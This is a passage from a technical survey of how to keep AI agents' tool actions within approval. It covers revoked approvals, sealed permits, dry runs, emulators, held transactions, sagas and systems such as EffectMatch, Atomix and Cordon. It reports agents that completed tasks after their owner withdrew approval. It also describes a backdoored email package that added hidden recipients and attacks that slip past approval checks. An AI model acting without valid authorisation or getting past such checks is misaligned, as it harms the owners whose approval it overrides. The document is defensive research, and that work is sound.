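Checking that the data hasn't changed doesn't reveal whether the owner has withdrawn approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent preparing to release new software. The owner then withdraws approval, but the software and its destination stay the same, so a version check passes and the release goes ahead.

This kind of failure has occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories for the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent software OpenClaw, all for problems the vendors have since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. In one of those, someone could rewrite a script file after an OpenClaw user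 had approved it and before it ran.

Agents often don't notice when an approval no longer holds. Partway through each of 36 test runs per model, the owner withdrew an approval or changed a fact it depended on. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authorisation in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents received a notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. A fixed script would ignore such a notice unless its author had written code to handle it, so the service that carries out the script's requests needs to check the approval itself.

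If one service keeps the approvals and another keeps the data, the data service can't see at the moment it writes whether an approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a short-lived permit. The approval service confirms that the approval still stands, then issues a permit for one exact change to one version of one record. The data service uses up the permit in the same step as it makes the change, so nobody can use it twice. A withdrawal may not take effect until the permit expires. If the permit lasts 60 seconds, the company might have to wait about a minute, plus any difference between the two services' clocks.

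### Boundary-State Control

Some systems combine these conditions into one. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, describes a sealed approval that covers the exact action, the caller's authority, the policy in force and the identity of the approved request. The seal also contains a random number that can be used only once:

seal = MAC(action, relevant state, random number)

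where MAC is a function that produces a code which nobody can forge without a secret key. When the program acts, the service that makes the change looks up the current authority, policy and approval, and computes the code again. If any of them has changed, the codes differ and the service refuses.

Shu tested this on 10,302 actions that AI agents had proposed in AgentDojo. A separate program then simulated changes such as a withdrawn permission or a different target. The changes made 4,403 of the actions invalid.

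| What the service checks | Invalid actions it carries out | Valid actions it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the original approval | 4,403 (100%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| Only that the action is the same | 2,665 (60.5%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| Only that the authority and other state are the same | 1,719 (39.0%) | 5,899 (100%) |
| Everything in the seal | 0 | 5,899 (100%) |

The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar problems, because every simulated change affected something that the seal covers. Shu therefore also tested the system on CONTINUITY, a suite of 2,560 attacks by other researchers. The system carried out an invalid action in 640 of them (25%). Most of these attacks changed facts that the seal left out, such as where a piece of data had come from or whether an earlier step had properly released it. CONTINUITY's own defence stopped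 all 2,560 attacks, but its designers built it around the same facts as the tests.

A condition protects only against changes to the facts it checks, however securely the service enforces it. This limit applies to the delete line too, because the trace above depends on a new order raising the version of the customer record. If the database keeps orders in a separate table and calculates the last order date on request, a new order might leave the version at 17, and the database would delete a customer who had bought something that afternoon.

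Zheng and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a program deletes a file only if nothing refers to it. When another program added a reference in a different table, the file's own version stayed the same, and both kinds of condition they tried on the file's record allowed the deletion. Adding a search for references to the delete command helped if the reference was already in place. If the other program was adding it at the same time, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. The only reliable solution was for both programs to lock the file's record before doing anything. The order system's programmers would have to add the same kind of lock, and the author of an AI-written plan usually can't make them do that.

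### Conditions that refuse too much

Naming more facts protects against more changes but causes more false alarms. Shu's first design included an internal identifier that the approval system sometimes regenerated without changing anyone's permissions. Each new identifier broke the seal, so the service refused valid actions until Shu removed the identifier from the design. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary advertisement updates could trigger their page monitor and interrupt an agent needlessly.

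Zheng and colleagues measured the false alarms from three kinds of condition. A global condition refuses if anything in the system has changed. A version condition refuses if the record has changed. A fact condition refuses only if a fact that matters to the action has changed, and could look like this for the account-closing script:

```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4417 AND last_order < '2024-12-01';
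```

In 1,600 trials per condition, the experimenters made a harmless change just before the write, such as adding an audit entry. They also tried five dangerous changes that the fact conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval or a second program already changing the same password.

| Condition | Harmless changes that caused a refusal | Unanticipated dangerous changes it stopped |
|---|---|---|
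| Global | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Version | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Fact | 0% | 0 of 5 |

The experimenters chose the mixture of changes, so a real database would have different rates. But the global condition raised more false alarms than the version condition and was no safer, which is a reason to be wary of using a single serial number for a large system. The choice between version and fact conditions is closer, because a version condition blocks many harmless actions but also catches dangerous changes to the record that nobody thought to name.

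For an irreversible step such as `deleteCustomer`, the version condition is probably the better choice. By the earlier calculation, one or two of the 200 customer records would change in eight hours, and a person could review those again in a few minutes. But if a background job updated every record each night, the condition would block the whole list every morning, and reviewers might start approving the new list without reading it. In that case, the company would do better to check only the facts that matter, such as the last order, the balance and any open complaints, and accept the risk of having missed one.

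Neither condition covers changes to the server's own code. If the database provider adds a rule at noon that deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer, each record's version and last order date stay the same, so the deletion still goes ahead.

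## Dry runs, emulators and held transactions

If a database provider changes what a deletion removes, a reviewer might find out by trying the deletion before approving it. Many services offer a dry run, a request that checks an operation or predicts its result without performing it. Some dry runs check only the caller's permissions, while others run much of the service's code and can reveal more of the operation's hidden effects.

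### Checking permission and format

Amazon EC2, which rents out servers, has a `DryRun` option that checks whether the caller has the required permissions without carrying out the request. According to AWS's *dryRun*, it returns an error either way, `DryRunOperation` if the caller has permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. A script that stops at any error, like the account-closing script, would stop even after a successful dry run.

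This option checks the credentials k in F_v(s, k, q, w), but not what the call will do. It would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent's token had permission to delete the volume.

The dry run in Amazon's encryption-key service also checks the request's parameters. AWS bills each dry run as a normal request and counts it towards the caller's quota, so previewing thousands of calls could delay the real ones. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) reports that Amazon's data-streaming service, Kinesis, gained a similar option on 1 September 2026.

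### Validating a request without saving it

Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, has a more thorough dry run. Normally, when a user sends the server a description of what should run, the server fills in missing fields with defaults, passes the description through admission controllers (programs that can change or refuse it), validates it and saves it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains that a dry run does all of this except saving the description.

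This kind of preview can reveal defaults. It might have shown Google's staff the one-year term their system assigned to UniSuper's private cloud, but they would still have had to know that the system deletes a private cloud when its term ends.

The dry run skips every step triggered by saving the description. Kubernetes chooses a machine and starts the software only after the server saves the description, so a description can pass the dry run and still fail because no machine has enough memory.

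An organisation can add its own admission controllers, and these may write to other systems. Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if every controller involved is declared to have no side effects during one, according to Kubernetes (2019). As with MCP's hints, the server has to rely on the author's declaration. Some built-in controllers do have side effects, such as reducing a user's remaining quota, so the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* lets them detect when a request is a dry run. A service may also behave differently in a preview than in a real run. In one bug reported to Red Hat, the output of a Kubernetes dry run still contained fields that the real run would remove.

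### Predicting the difference

A Terraform plan goes further and predicts what will happen to each resource. In an example from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer changes only a secret key. Terraform can't change the key in place, so the plan lists one resource to destroy and one to create. A reviewer who saw only the edited line would probably not expect Terraform to destroy anything.

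The plan also uses "known after apply" to mark values that the cloud provider will choose, and a saved plan lists them in a field called `after_unknown`. For the new server in HashiCorp's example, the unknown values include its identifier, its location and whether it will have a public internet address. A security reviewer would want to know about the public address before approving the plan.

A predicted difference also depends on what the tool takes as the starting point. Standard change sets in AWS CloudFormation preview an update by comparing the new template with the last one deployed, so they leave out any changes made by hand since then. In November 2025, AWS introduced a version that also compares the new template with the actual infrastructure (AWS, 2025). Even an accurate comparison doesn't ensure that the update will work, as AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets*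 warns.

These tools predict effects from rules that their programmers wrote. Deleting a customer in Stripe also cancels the customer's subscriptions, and a similar tool for Stripe would list those cancellations only if its programmers had known about them and written a rule for them.

### Previewing several calls in a row

A dry run leaves the remote state unchanged, which causes a problem for plans with several calls. In a real run, the second call acts on the state s₁ left by the first. If a reviewer previews the calls separately, both start from the original state s₀.

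Suppose the customer database refuses to delete anyone with a positive balance, and a refund sets the balance to zero. The preview of the refund succeeds, but the preview of the deletion fails because the balance has not actually changed, although the real script would work. It is more dangerous when previews pass a script that would break a rule. In the ServiceNow example from *World of Workflows*, separate previews would pass both asset assignments, even though the first lowers the user's clearance and makes the second a violation.

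### Running the plan on a copy

A company can avoid this problem by copying its database and running the whole script on the copy. Some databases can create a branch, which shares stored data with the original until one of them changes, so even a large database takes little time and space to copy. The script runs against the real triggers, cascading deletes and data, and the company can see what changed by comparing the copy before and after the run.

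A recent copy of Atlassian's production data would have contained the site identifiers that were missing from its test environment. Running the script on that copy would have deleted 883 copied sites, and someone could have noticed the deletions before the real run.

The copy must not be able to contact real customers or other companies, or the trial run would send real emails and pay real refunds. But if the company blocks those messages, it won't learn how the recipients would have responded. The table shows what each kind of preview could reveal about the invented effects of `deleteCustomer` traced earlier.

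| Effect | Permission check | Validation without saving | Predicted difference | Run on a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's record disappears | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses, orders and tickets disappear | No | No | If the tool includes the rule | Yes |
| Last year's sales totals fall | No | No | If the tool includes the rule | Yes |
| The customer gets a farewell email | No | Only the default `notify: true` | If the tool includes the rule | Only the attempt to send it |
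| The billing service cancels a subscription | No | No | If the tool includes the rule | Only the attempt to notify the service |
| The billing service sends a final bill | No | No | Unlikely | No |
| A job erases the customer's files after 30 days | No | No | Unlikely | Only if someone runs the job early |

A copy also goes out of date, and it can't reproduce the timing of the real run or the actions of other clients.

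### Emulators of cloud services

The company can't copy its payment processor's database, because another company owns it. Developers in this position often test with an emulator, a program that imitates a service's API on their own computers. An emulator saves money and can't harm real data, but it's only useful as a preview if it behaves like the real service.

Mazhar, Alam and colleagues, in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, tested two popular emulators, Azurite for Microsoft's Azure storage services and LocalStack for Amazon's. They sent the same calls to each emulator and to the real service, then compared the responses and the stored data. Of 255 kinds of call, 94 (37%) behaved differently for at least some inputs. The emulators' developers had certified 37 of those 94 as fully supported.

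Seven differences would be especially hard to notice, because the response was the same and only the stored data differed. For example, when asked to restore a deleted storage container, Azure brought back its contents, while Azurite gave the same response but created an empty container.

Some differences between the emulators and the real services concerned timing and permission. Azure deletes containers in the background, so a program that deletes a container and immediately recreates it under the same name gets an error. The same program always works on the Azurite emulator. In 8% of the differences, the emulators accepted requests without the authorisation that the real services require.

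Mazhar and colleagues also ran the existing tests of ten software projects on both the emulators and the real services, and some results differed in five of the projects. Of the 100 tests with different results, 96 passed on the emulator and failed on the real service. This is more dangerous than the reverse for a reviewer relying on the emulator, who would miss the failure. But 79 of those came from a single project, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere.

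Emulators also cover only part of what the real services offer. In *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that Moto, the software behind LocalStack, supported 236 of the 731 calls in four Amazon services, or 32%.

### Emulators written by language models

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose having a language model write the emulator from the provider's documentation. The model describes each resource as a state machine, which lists the resource's properties, the calls that can change them and the conditions for each call. One condition might be that a public internet address can't be deleted while it's attached to a network interface. Fixed software then runs these descriptions, and automatic checks reject some kinds of mistake, such as a read operation that changes data.

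They tested this on 12 sequences of calls, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The state-machine emulator matched Amazon's responses in 11 sequences. An emulator that the same model wrote as ordinary code, straight from the documentation, matched in three. For example, this second emulator reported success for starting a server that was already running, where Amazon returns an error. The test is very small, and the model is old.

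An emulator built from documentation will also lack any effect that the documentation omits. Bhatnagar and colleagues plan to reduce this problem by running test sequences on both the emulator and the real service and correcting the differences. Testing a deletion or a refund this way would require a test account.

### Language models that play the service

A language model can also stand in for a service directly by making up a response to each call. ToolEmu (2023) did this to let researchers look for risky behaviour in AI agents without giving them real tools. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ToolEmu worked from written descriptions of the tools and that its designers checked only whether the responses were plausible. That was enough to study what an agent would do, but a reviewer who wants to know what the real service will do needs accurate responses.

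Zhang measured the accuracy of MIRAGE, a system in which a model answers each request and keeps track of earlier ones. The tests covered 110 scenarios across 14 pairs, each consisting of a real service and a program that calls it. A scenario passed only if the response codes, the structure and the values the calling program reads all matched the real service, apart from legitimate variations such as timestamps. The table gives the average share of scenarios that passed.

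| What stands in for the service | Scenarios with the right values |
|---|---|
| Replayed recordings of past calls | 0% |
| Rules extracted from past calls | 1% |
| Recorded responses adapted to the new request | 7% |
| A model without the service's source code | 18% |
| A model with the source code | 93% |

The scenarios focused on errors and unusual cases, which recordings rarely contain. One payment service declined charges above $100, but the replayed recordings returned an approval for a charge of $100.01 because nobody had recorded a decline. A similar emulator would not show a reviewer that the account-closing script deletes customers after a declined refund.

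Stronger models did little to make up for missing source code. Zhang gave Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 the 90 scenarios that the original model, Claude Sonnet, had failed without the code, and together they fixed only 11. Adding one example response raised the share of scenarios with the right structure from 33% to 77%. The missing information therefore seems to matter more than the model's ability.

Most payment processors don't publish their source code, so a simulation of one would probably perform more like the model that had no access to source code. Even the 93% figure covers only responses, so it doesn't show whether a simulated deletion would also include a change that the real service makes without reporting it.

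### Invoice 4711

A held transaction makes changes in the real database but keeps them reversible until someone inspects and commits them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that uses held transactions to compare what an AI agent's action did with what someone approved.

In their main example, an agent has approval to change the status of invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The database has a trigger that also inserts a notification, which nobody approved. EffectMatch handles the action as follows:

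1. The application states the approved outcome, and EffectMatch ties this approval to the current data and to one execution.
2. EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could have a lasting effect. It must be able to observe or block each of them.
3. The database runs the command in a transaction that stays open. The command reports success.
4. Audit triggers record every write, including the one made by the hidden trigger. EffectMatch also makes the database run any triggers that it would normally postpone until the end of the transaction.
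5. EffectMatch finds the extra notification and cancels the transaction. The invoice is still pending, and there is no notification.
6. EffectMatch saves the rejection, so programs that start later don't go on to tasks that depend on the payment.

Reading back the invoice during step 3 would have shown the status "paid" and missed the notification.

Nobody could have predicted the notification from the request alone. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, although one action in each pair had a harmful hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the pairs and approved 8, which let through 8 correct actions and 8 harmful ones. Even a more capable reviewer would let through one harmful action for every correct one it approved. Checking the changes after execution distinguished the actions in all 38 pairs.

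### Exact, diverged and indeterminate

The approved outcome A is the list of lasting changes that someone accepts before the action runs. The observed outcome E is the list of changes that the action actually made. For invoice 4711,

A = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid, insert notification for invoice 4711}

Both lists count repeats, so two identical notifications would be two entries. E is complete if it covers every change that the action made within a stated boundary, such as a particular set of database tables. EffectMatch then gives one of three verdicts:

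- **Exact**: E is complete and equal to A.
- **Diverged**: E is complete and differs from A.
- **Indeterminate**: EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete.

Invoice 4711 gets the verdict "diverged".

The comparison is only as precise as the lists. If they record just which tables changed and how many times, two imports of 200 customers look the same even if one contains a misspelled name. Lists that record only the difference between the start and the end omit any change that the action later reverses.

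Writing A takes more work than approving a call. In one test, a customer has received a phone from an order and wants to cancel the part that hasn't shipped, a phone case. The approved outcome lists the new status of the order, the new status of the case, a refund of 35 and the refund method, and everything else must stay the same. When the experimenters raised the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it.

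The agent must not supply either list, because it would then be checking its own work. In the experiments, people wrote the rules for A by hand for only three of the 21 database tasks they had listed, because the others needed features the prototype lacked or involved things it could not yet check, such as new triggers.

For the account-closing script, A would have to include every side effect the company accepts from a deletion, such as the lost orders and the changed sales totals. The first held run would probably end in "diverged", and the company could see from the list of unexpected changes which rules it had overlooked.

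### Promotable, mediated and opaque services

EffectMatch can undo a wrong result only if the service lets it hold the changes. Zhang and colleagues divide services into three classes:

| Class | What EffectMatch controls | When it checks the outcome | What it does about a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotable | It can hold the changes and decide whether to commit them | Before they become permanent | Discards them |
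| Mediated | It sends every request itself, and the service recognises repeated requests | After sending the request | Records it and stops dependent work |
| Opaque | It can restrict the requests that go through it, but nothing more | After sending the request, from whatever evidence is available | Records it and stops dependent work |

A database that the company runs is usually promotable. So is a service that lets a client prepare a draft and confirm it later.

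For a mediated service, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved outcome, and only EffectMatch holds the credential, so an agent or a faulty tool can't add anything to the request. The backdoor in `postmark-mcp` added a hidden recipient to each email. EffectMatch would have stopped this if the company had sent its emails through the gateway instead of the package, but it would not have stopped Postmark's own servers from doing something unexpected.

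In the account-closing script, the customer database might be promotable if the company hosts it. The payment processor could be mediated if it accepts idempotency keys and the company can route every refund through one gateway. The mail provider is probably opaque, in which case the script's last line would take effect before anyone could check it.

### How EffectMatch performed

Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on three sets of tasks. The three database tasks ran in PostgreSQL and involved moving customer records, rearranging a staff hierarchy and compiling sales charts. The business tasks used simulated tools and covered shopping, customer support and travel. For 12 of them, they worked out A from the customer's request and the starting data. For a set of 206, they ran each task correctly once and used the result as A.

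The experimenters injected the faults themselves, for example by leaving out a write, repeating one or changing a value. The table counts only the faulty runs that ended in a wrong result. Each case ran three times.

| Tasks | Correct runs that EffectMatch saved | Wrong results saved by direct execution | Wrong results saved by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
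| 12 business tasks | 36 of 36 | 117 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| 206 business tasks | 618 of 618 | 492 of 492 | 0 of 492 |

Two simpler safeguards did worse. A program that checked the text of database commands caught all nine unapproved writes visible in that text, but none of the 27 wrong results that came from hidden triggers. On the 206 business tasks, discarding every run in which a tool reported an error still let through 276 wrong results. It also discarded 21 correct runs that had recovered from an error.

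Comparing outcomes also avoids some unnecessary refusals. On the 12 business tasks, 27 of the 36 runs with a repeated call still reached the approved result. EffectMatch saved all 27, while the error-based safeguard blocked 12 of them.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because every wrong result counted in the table differed from the right answer in something EffectMatch compared. On the 206 tasks, the right answer came from a correct run of the same task, which a company wouldn't have for a new request. The results do show that the comparison works when someone supplies a correct A and a complete E. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction could also catch the extra write if it had the same two lists.

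In another test, three agent setups generated their own calls for six of the business tasks. With EffectMatch, they saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. The other three runs succeeded when repeated, after the experimenters fixed how EffectMatch finished a task. EffectMatch's checks typically added about one millisecond to a simulated business task, and checking the routes to lasting effects added about 15 milliseconds to a PostgreSQL operation.

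### Effects outside the boundary

EffectMatch depends on the observed outcome being complete. When the experimenters deliberately left the extra write out of E, the two lists matched and EffectMatch saved the wrong result in all 20 runs. An effect that the observer can't see would cause the same mistake if EffectMatch wrongly treated E as complete.

For PostgreSQL, EffectMatch tries to prevent this by inspecting the database's live configuration before the command runs and again before it commits. If it finds a route it can neither observe nor block, such as a function that reaches another database, it refuses to run the command. This is safe, but a company whose triggers contact outside services would have to remove or register those routes first. An administrator also has to keep the permissions and trigger code unchanged during the run.

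Some effects begin only after the commit, so someone inspecting a held transaction wouldn't see them. Examples are the emails and queued jobs that Salesforce starts at that point, and the job that erases a customer's files 30 days later. Cancelling a transaction may not undo everything either. PostgreSQL doesn't take back numbers that a cancelled transaction has drawn from a counter, so the next invoice might skip a number.

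Holding a transaction also delays other clients. EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the transaction ends, which does little harm if a program makes the comparison in milliseconds. If a person took an hour to read the changes, nobody else could update those tables for that hour. A copy or branch therefore suits human review better, although the approved changes must then run again on the real data, which may have changed since the copy or branch was made.

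When another company runs the service, the check happens too late to prevent the effect. In one test, a simulated remote service made an unapproved change along with the approved one. EffectMatch detected the mismatch in all 20 runs and stopped the next step, but the unapproved change remained.

Zhang and colleagues also tested real requests to GitHub. After changing an issue (a problem report), the software read back five fields: title, body, state, labels and assignees. In 40 runs, the experimenters changed the title separately, and the software detected the change every time. But it couldn't identify who had made the change, and it would have missed any effect outside those five fields, such as an email to everyone following the issue.

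A company can't fix this by checking more fields, because the provider decides which fields its API exposes. If the payment processor reported that it had paid customer 4417 $50, the company could confirm the amount and still not know whether the processor had also flagged the customer for fraud. Only the processor could establish that its list of changes was complete, so the company would have to trust that list.

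## Staging, compensation and the limits of undo

The account-closing company can't hold a transaction open inside its payment processor's database, but it can limit the damage if the script fails halfway. It can stage an effect by delaying the request until the rest of the plan has succeeded. It can also compensate for an effect it can't erase by taking a later action meant to offset it.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

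*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by what a second action can do about the first. If a(s) is the state that action a leaves when it starts from state s, then a is

- reversible if some action a⁻¹ restores the original state, so that a⁻¹(a(s)) = s;
- compensable if nothing restores s exactly, but some action c leaves an acceptable state c(a(s));
- irreversible if no such action exists, or if it costs too much.

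The script's three writes could each fall into a different class:

| Call | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `deleteCustomer` | Reversible at best | The provider may keep deleted records for 30 days |
| `refund` | Compensable | The company can charge the customer the same amount |
| `mail.send` | Irreversible | The company can send a correction, but the customer can't unread the first email |

Compensating for an effect does not erase it. If the company refunds $50 and then charges the customer $50 to reverse the refund, the customer's bank statement shows both transactions. The customer may also have spent the money in between, and the charge could overdraw the account.

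These classes depend on the circumstances as well as the call. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, the caller must have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In the deletion traced earlier, the billing service cancelled the customer's subscription, so restoring the record wouldn't be enough. How to classify a refund is debatable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists executing a payment as irreversible, and a refund is also irreversible if the company can't recover the money without the customer's agreement.

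Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 49 restorable or compensable, 39 hard to recover from, and 115 irreversible. AI systems helped draft these labels. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo, so the labels may overstate how easily the tools' effects can be undone.

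### When undo erases someone else's work

Restoring an old copy can destroy changes that other people have made since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, changed a different paragraph themselves, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later change in all four test files. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it did nothing and left the decision to a person. The third, a three-way merge, compares both versions with the original. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits were on the same line, it also left the decision to a person.

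In a database test, an agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table destroyed the row but returned the database to its original state, so a check that only compared the database before and after would have passed. The database tool also committed each update before returning a result, so a later `ROLLBACK` command had nothing to undo.

The company would have the same problem if customer 4417 signed up again before it restored the deleted record. A conditional write helps because it can restore the old record only if no newer one exists.

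### The saga pattern

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for long jobs that would otherwise lock a database for hours. As DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* describes it, a saga is a sequence of transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. Each step commits immediately, so other programs can see its effects before the saga finishes. If step k fails, the program runs

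Cₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₂, …, C₁

in that order. It doesn't run Cₖ, because a step that failed should have left nothing to offset.

Suppose the script treats each customer as one saga, and the mail provider rejects the farewell email to customer 4417.

| Step | Call | Refund the customer holds | Customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Refund $50 | $50 | Present |
| T₂ | Delete the customer | $50 | Deleted |
| T₃ | Send the email, which fails | $50 | Deleted |
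| C₂ | Restore the record | $50 | Present |
| C₁ | Charge the customer $50 | $0 | Present |

The reverse order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Here, the charge may need card details that come back only with the record.

Suppose the customer has cancelled the card, so C₁ fails. The record has been restored, but the customer still has the $50. If the script restored a copy of the record from before the refund, it lists the $50 as owed to the customer. Next month's run could pay it again, and an idempotency key that includes the month wouldn't prevent this.

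If a compensation fails, a saga has no further compensation for that failure. arc42's *saga pattern* recommends retrying the failed compensation, then calling an operator if it keeps failing. Each compensation therefore has to be idempotent, as Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* also requires.

Undoing the earlier steps was also a poor choice in this example, since only the email had failed. A saga can have a pivot, a step after which the program stops undoing and instead retries the remaining steps until they succeed. If the deletion is the pivot, the script keeps the refund and the deletion and retries the email later.

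Some systems ask a language model to work out the compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may choose the wrong call or give it the wrong inputs. *POLAR* (2026) objects that people can audit this kind of recovery only after it has run. A plan written as code can include the compensations in its text, which lets people review them before the plan runs and reduces the risk of wrong calls or inputs. For example, a reviewer can check that the script saves the customer's record before deleting it, since C₂ may need that copy.

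### Try-confirm-cancel and the outbox

Try-confirm-cancel replaces each step with a reservation that the program later confirms or cancels. The script would first reserve $50 for the customer through the payment service and mark the account "closing" in the database. If both reservations succeed, the script confirms them; otherwise, it cancels any it made. Cancelling is cleaner than charging the customer to recover the $50, because the customer never receives it.

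The method works only if every service involved offers all three calls, which a mail provider usually doesn't. The confirmations can also fail. If the payment service confirms and the database then goes down, the script has to keep retrying the database confirmation, and the database must keep its reservation until that confirmation succeeds.

An outbox suits messages better. When the program changes a customer's record, it adds the email to a table in the same database transaction. A separate program reads the table and sends the emails after the transaction commits. If the transaction fails, the database saves neither the change nor the email. If the first program crashes after the commit, the email is still in the table. But if the sending program crashes just after sending an email, it could send it again when it restarts.

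### Atomix

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let users check what an AI-written action did after it ran, instead of judging the code beforehand. Users could undo the action where possible, and the system would limit the damage where they couldn't. This is little help with a farewell email to a customer, who may read it before anyone has checked it.

Atomix, a system that runs AI agents' tool calls as transactions, combines undo with delay. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix handles the trip as follows:

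1. An adapter for each tool states which resources the call touches, how to undo it, and whether it is reversible.
2. The three reservations run immediately and return real confirmations. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued.
3. Once every call has returned, Atomix seals the transaction, so the agent can't add anything to it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, then checks that nothing the agent read has changed.
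5. If all is well, Atomix sends the email. Otherwise, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

For step 4, Atomix numbers transactions in sequence. Each resource r has a frontier F(r), which may rise to e only when every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit when

F(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

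Suppose transaction 7 cancels an order and transaction 8 changes its delivery address. Transaction 8 has to wait for transaction 7. By then the order has changed since transaction 8 read it, so Atomix aborts transaction 8 and retries it with the new data.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested fault recovery on 30 online-retail tasks with GPT-4.1. Each tool call had a 10% or 30% chance of a fault, such as a lost reply. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unwanted effects. In a separate test, a workflow had to be cancelled 500 times with an email pending, and the researchers counted how many of those emails still went out.

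| Method | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Unwanted emails, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restart from a saved checkpoint | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

All five methods delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Atomix's lead over checkpoints in the first test may be due to chance, since it is one task at the higher fault rate. Mohammadi and colleagues also wrote their own simplified versions of the other methods, so a carefully built saga might do better. The email results are more convincing because they follow from how the methods work, since a saga sends the email and cannot retrieve it.

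In the contention test, four agents tried to cancel or change the same orders. Without coordination, they broke a rule about five times per run, for example by changing an order that another agent had cancelled. With Atomix, there were no violations in 100 runs. Locking the whole workflow also prevented violations, but made each task wait 112 milliseconds on average. Atomix's bookkeeping took about eight microseconds per step.

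A harder test combined faults, contention and an irreversible confirmation. At the higher fault rate, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly, and three other methods finished 62% or 63%. Atomix's main advantage is needing less code for each tool, about 17 lines compared with 50 for try-confirm-cancel.

Atomix relies on each tool being labelled correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Atomix also doesn't check whether an effect makes sense. In another test, it committed all 22 invalid changes until the researchers added a separate check.

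### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases an effect only after checking the whole task that led to it. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message for a team channel. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the message may reveal the key.

Cordon applies local file changes to a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace a message back to the logs even if the wording has changed. It then checks the task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. Cordon applies the file changes and sends the messages if the task passes, and discards both if it doesn't.

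Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out the effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late, while the team's own system, Cordon, stopped all 45. The same team designed the workflows and Cordon's checks, so Cordon would probably miss some risks it wasn't built for. On ordinary tasks, Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success rate.

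They also tested recovery from five kinds of failed step, three times each. Cordon typically rolled back the files in about four milliseconds, and the task could resume all 15 times. Resetting the files with Git, a common version-control tool, left new files behind, and no task could resume. Deleting those files as well let 12 of the 15 resume. None of these tests involved undoing an effect at another company.

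Cordon's delay depends mostly on how long people take to approve risky effects. When someone approved every risky effect, the average task took 31 seconds, compared with 26 for the unprotected agent. Excluding the wait for approval, tasks took about a quarter less time than the unprotected agent's. Chen and colleagues didn't report a contention test like the one for Atomix.

Keeping failed work separate may also help the agent itself. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) tested a data-analysis agent that discards failed steps. Its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could alter its files and memory. But scores on these tasks varied a lot between runs, so chance may explain part of the drop.

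### Other people can act before the compensation

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a supplier that starts work after receiving an offer. The company then withdraws the offer, but that doesn't undo the work already done. Atomix has this weakness too. It stops its own later transactions from building on unsettled changes, but outsiders can see a reservation as soon as the agent makes it.

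Staging avoids the problem if the service can hide an effect until it is final, for example by saving an offer as a draft. If the service can't, a status such as "closing" can show other programs that a record may change back, but only if they check the status.

### A compensation is another remote call

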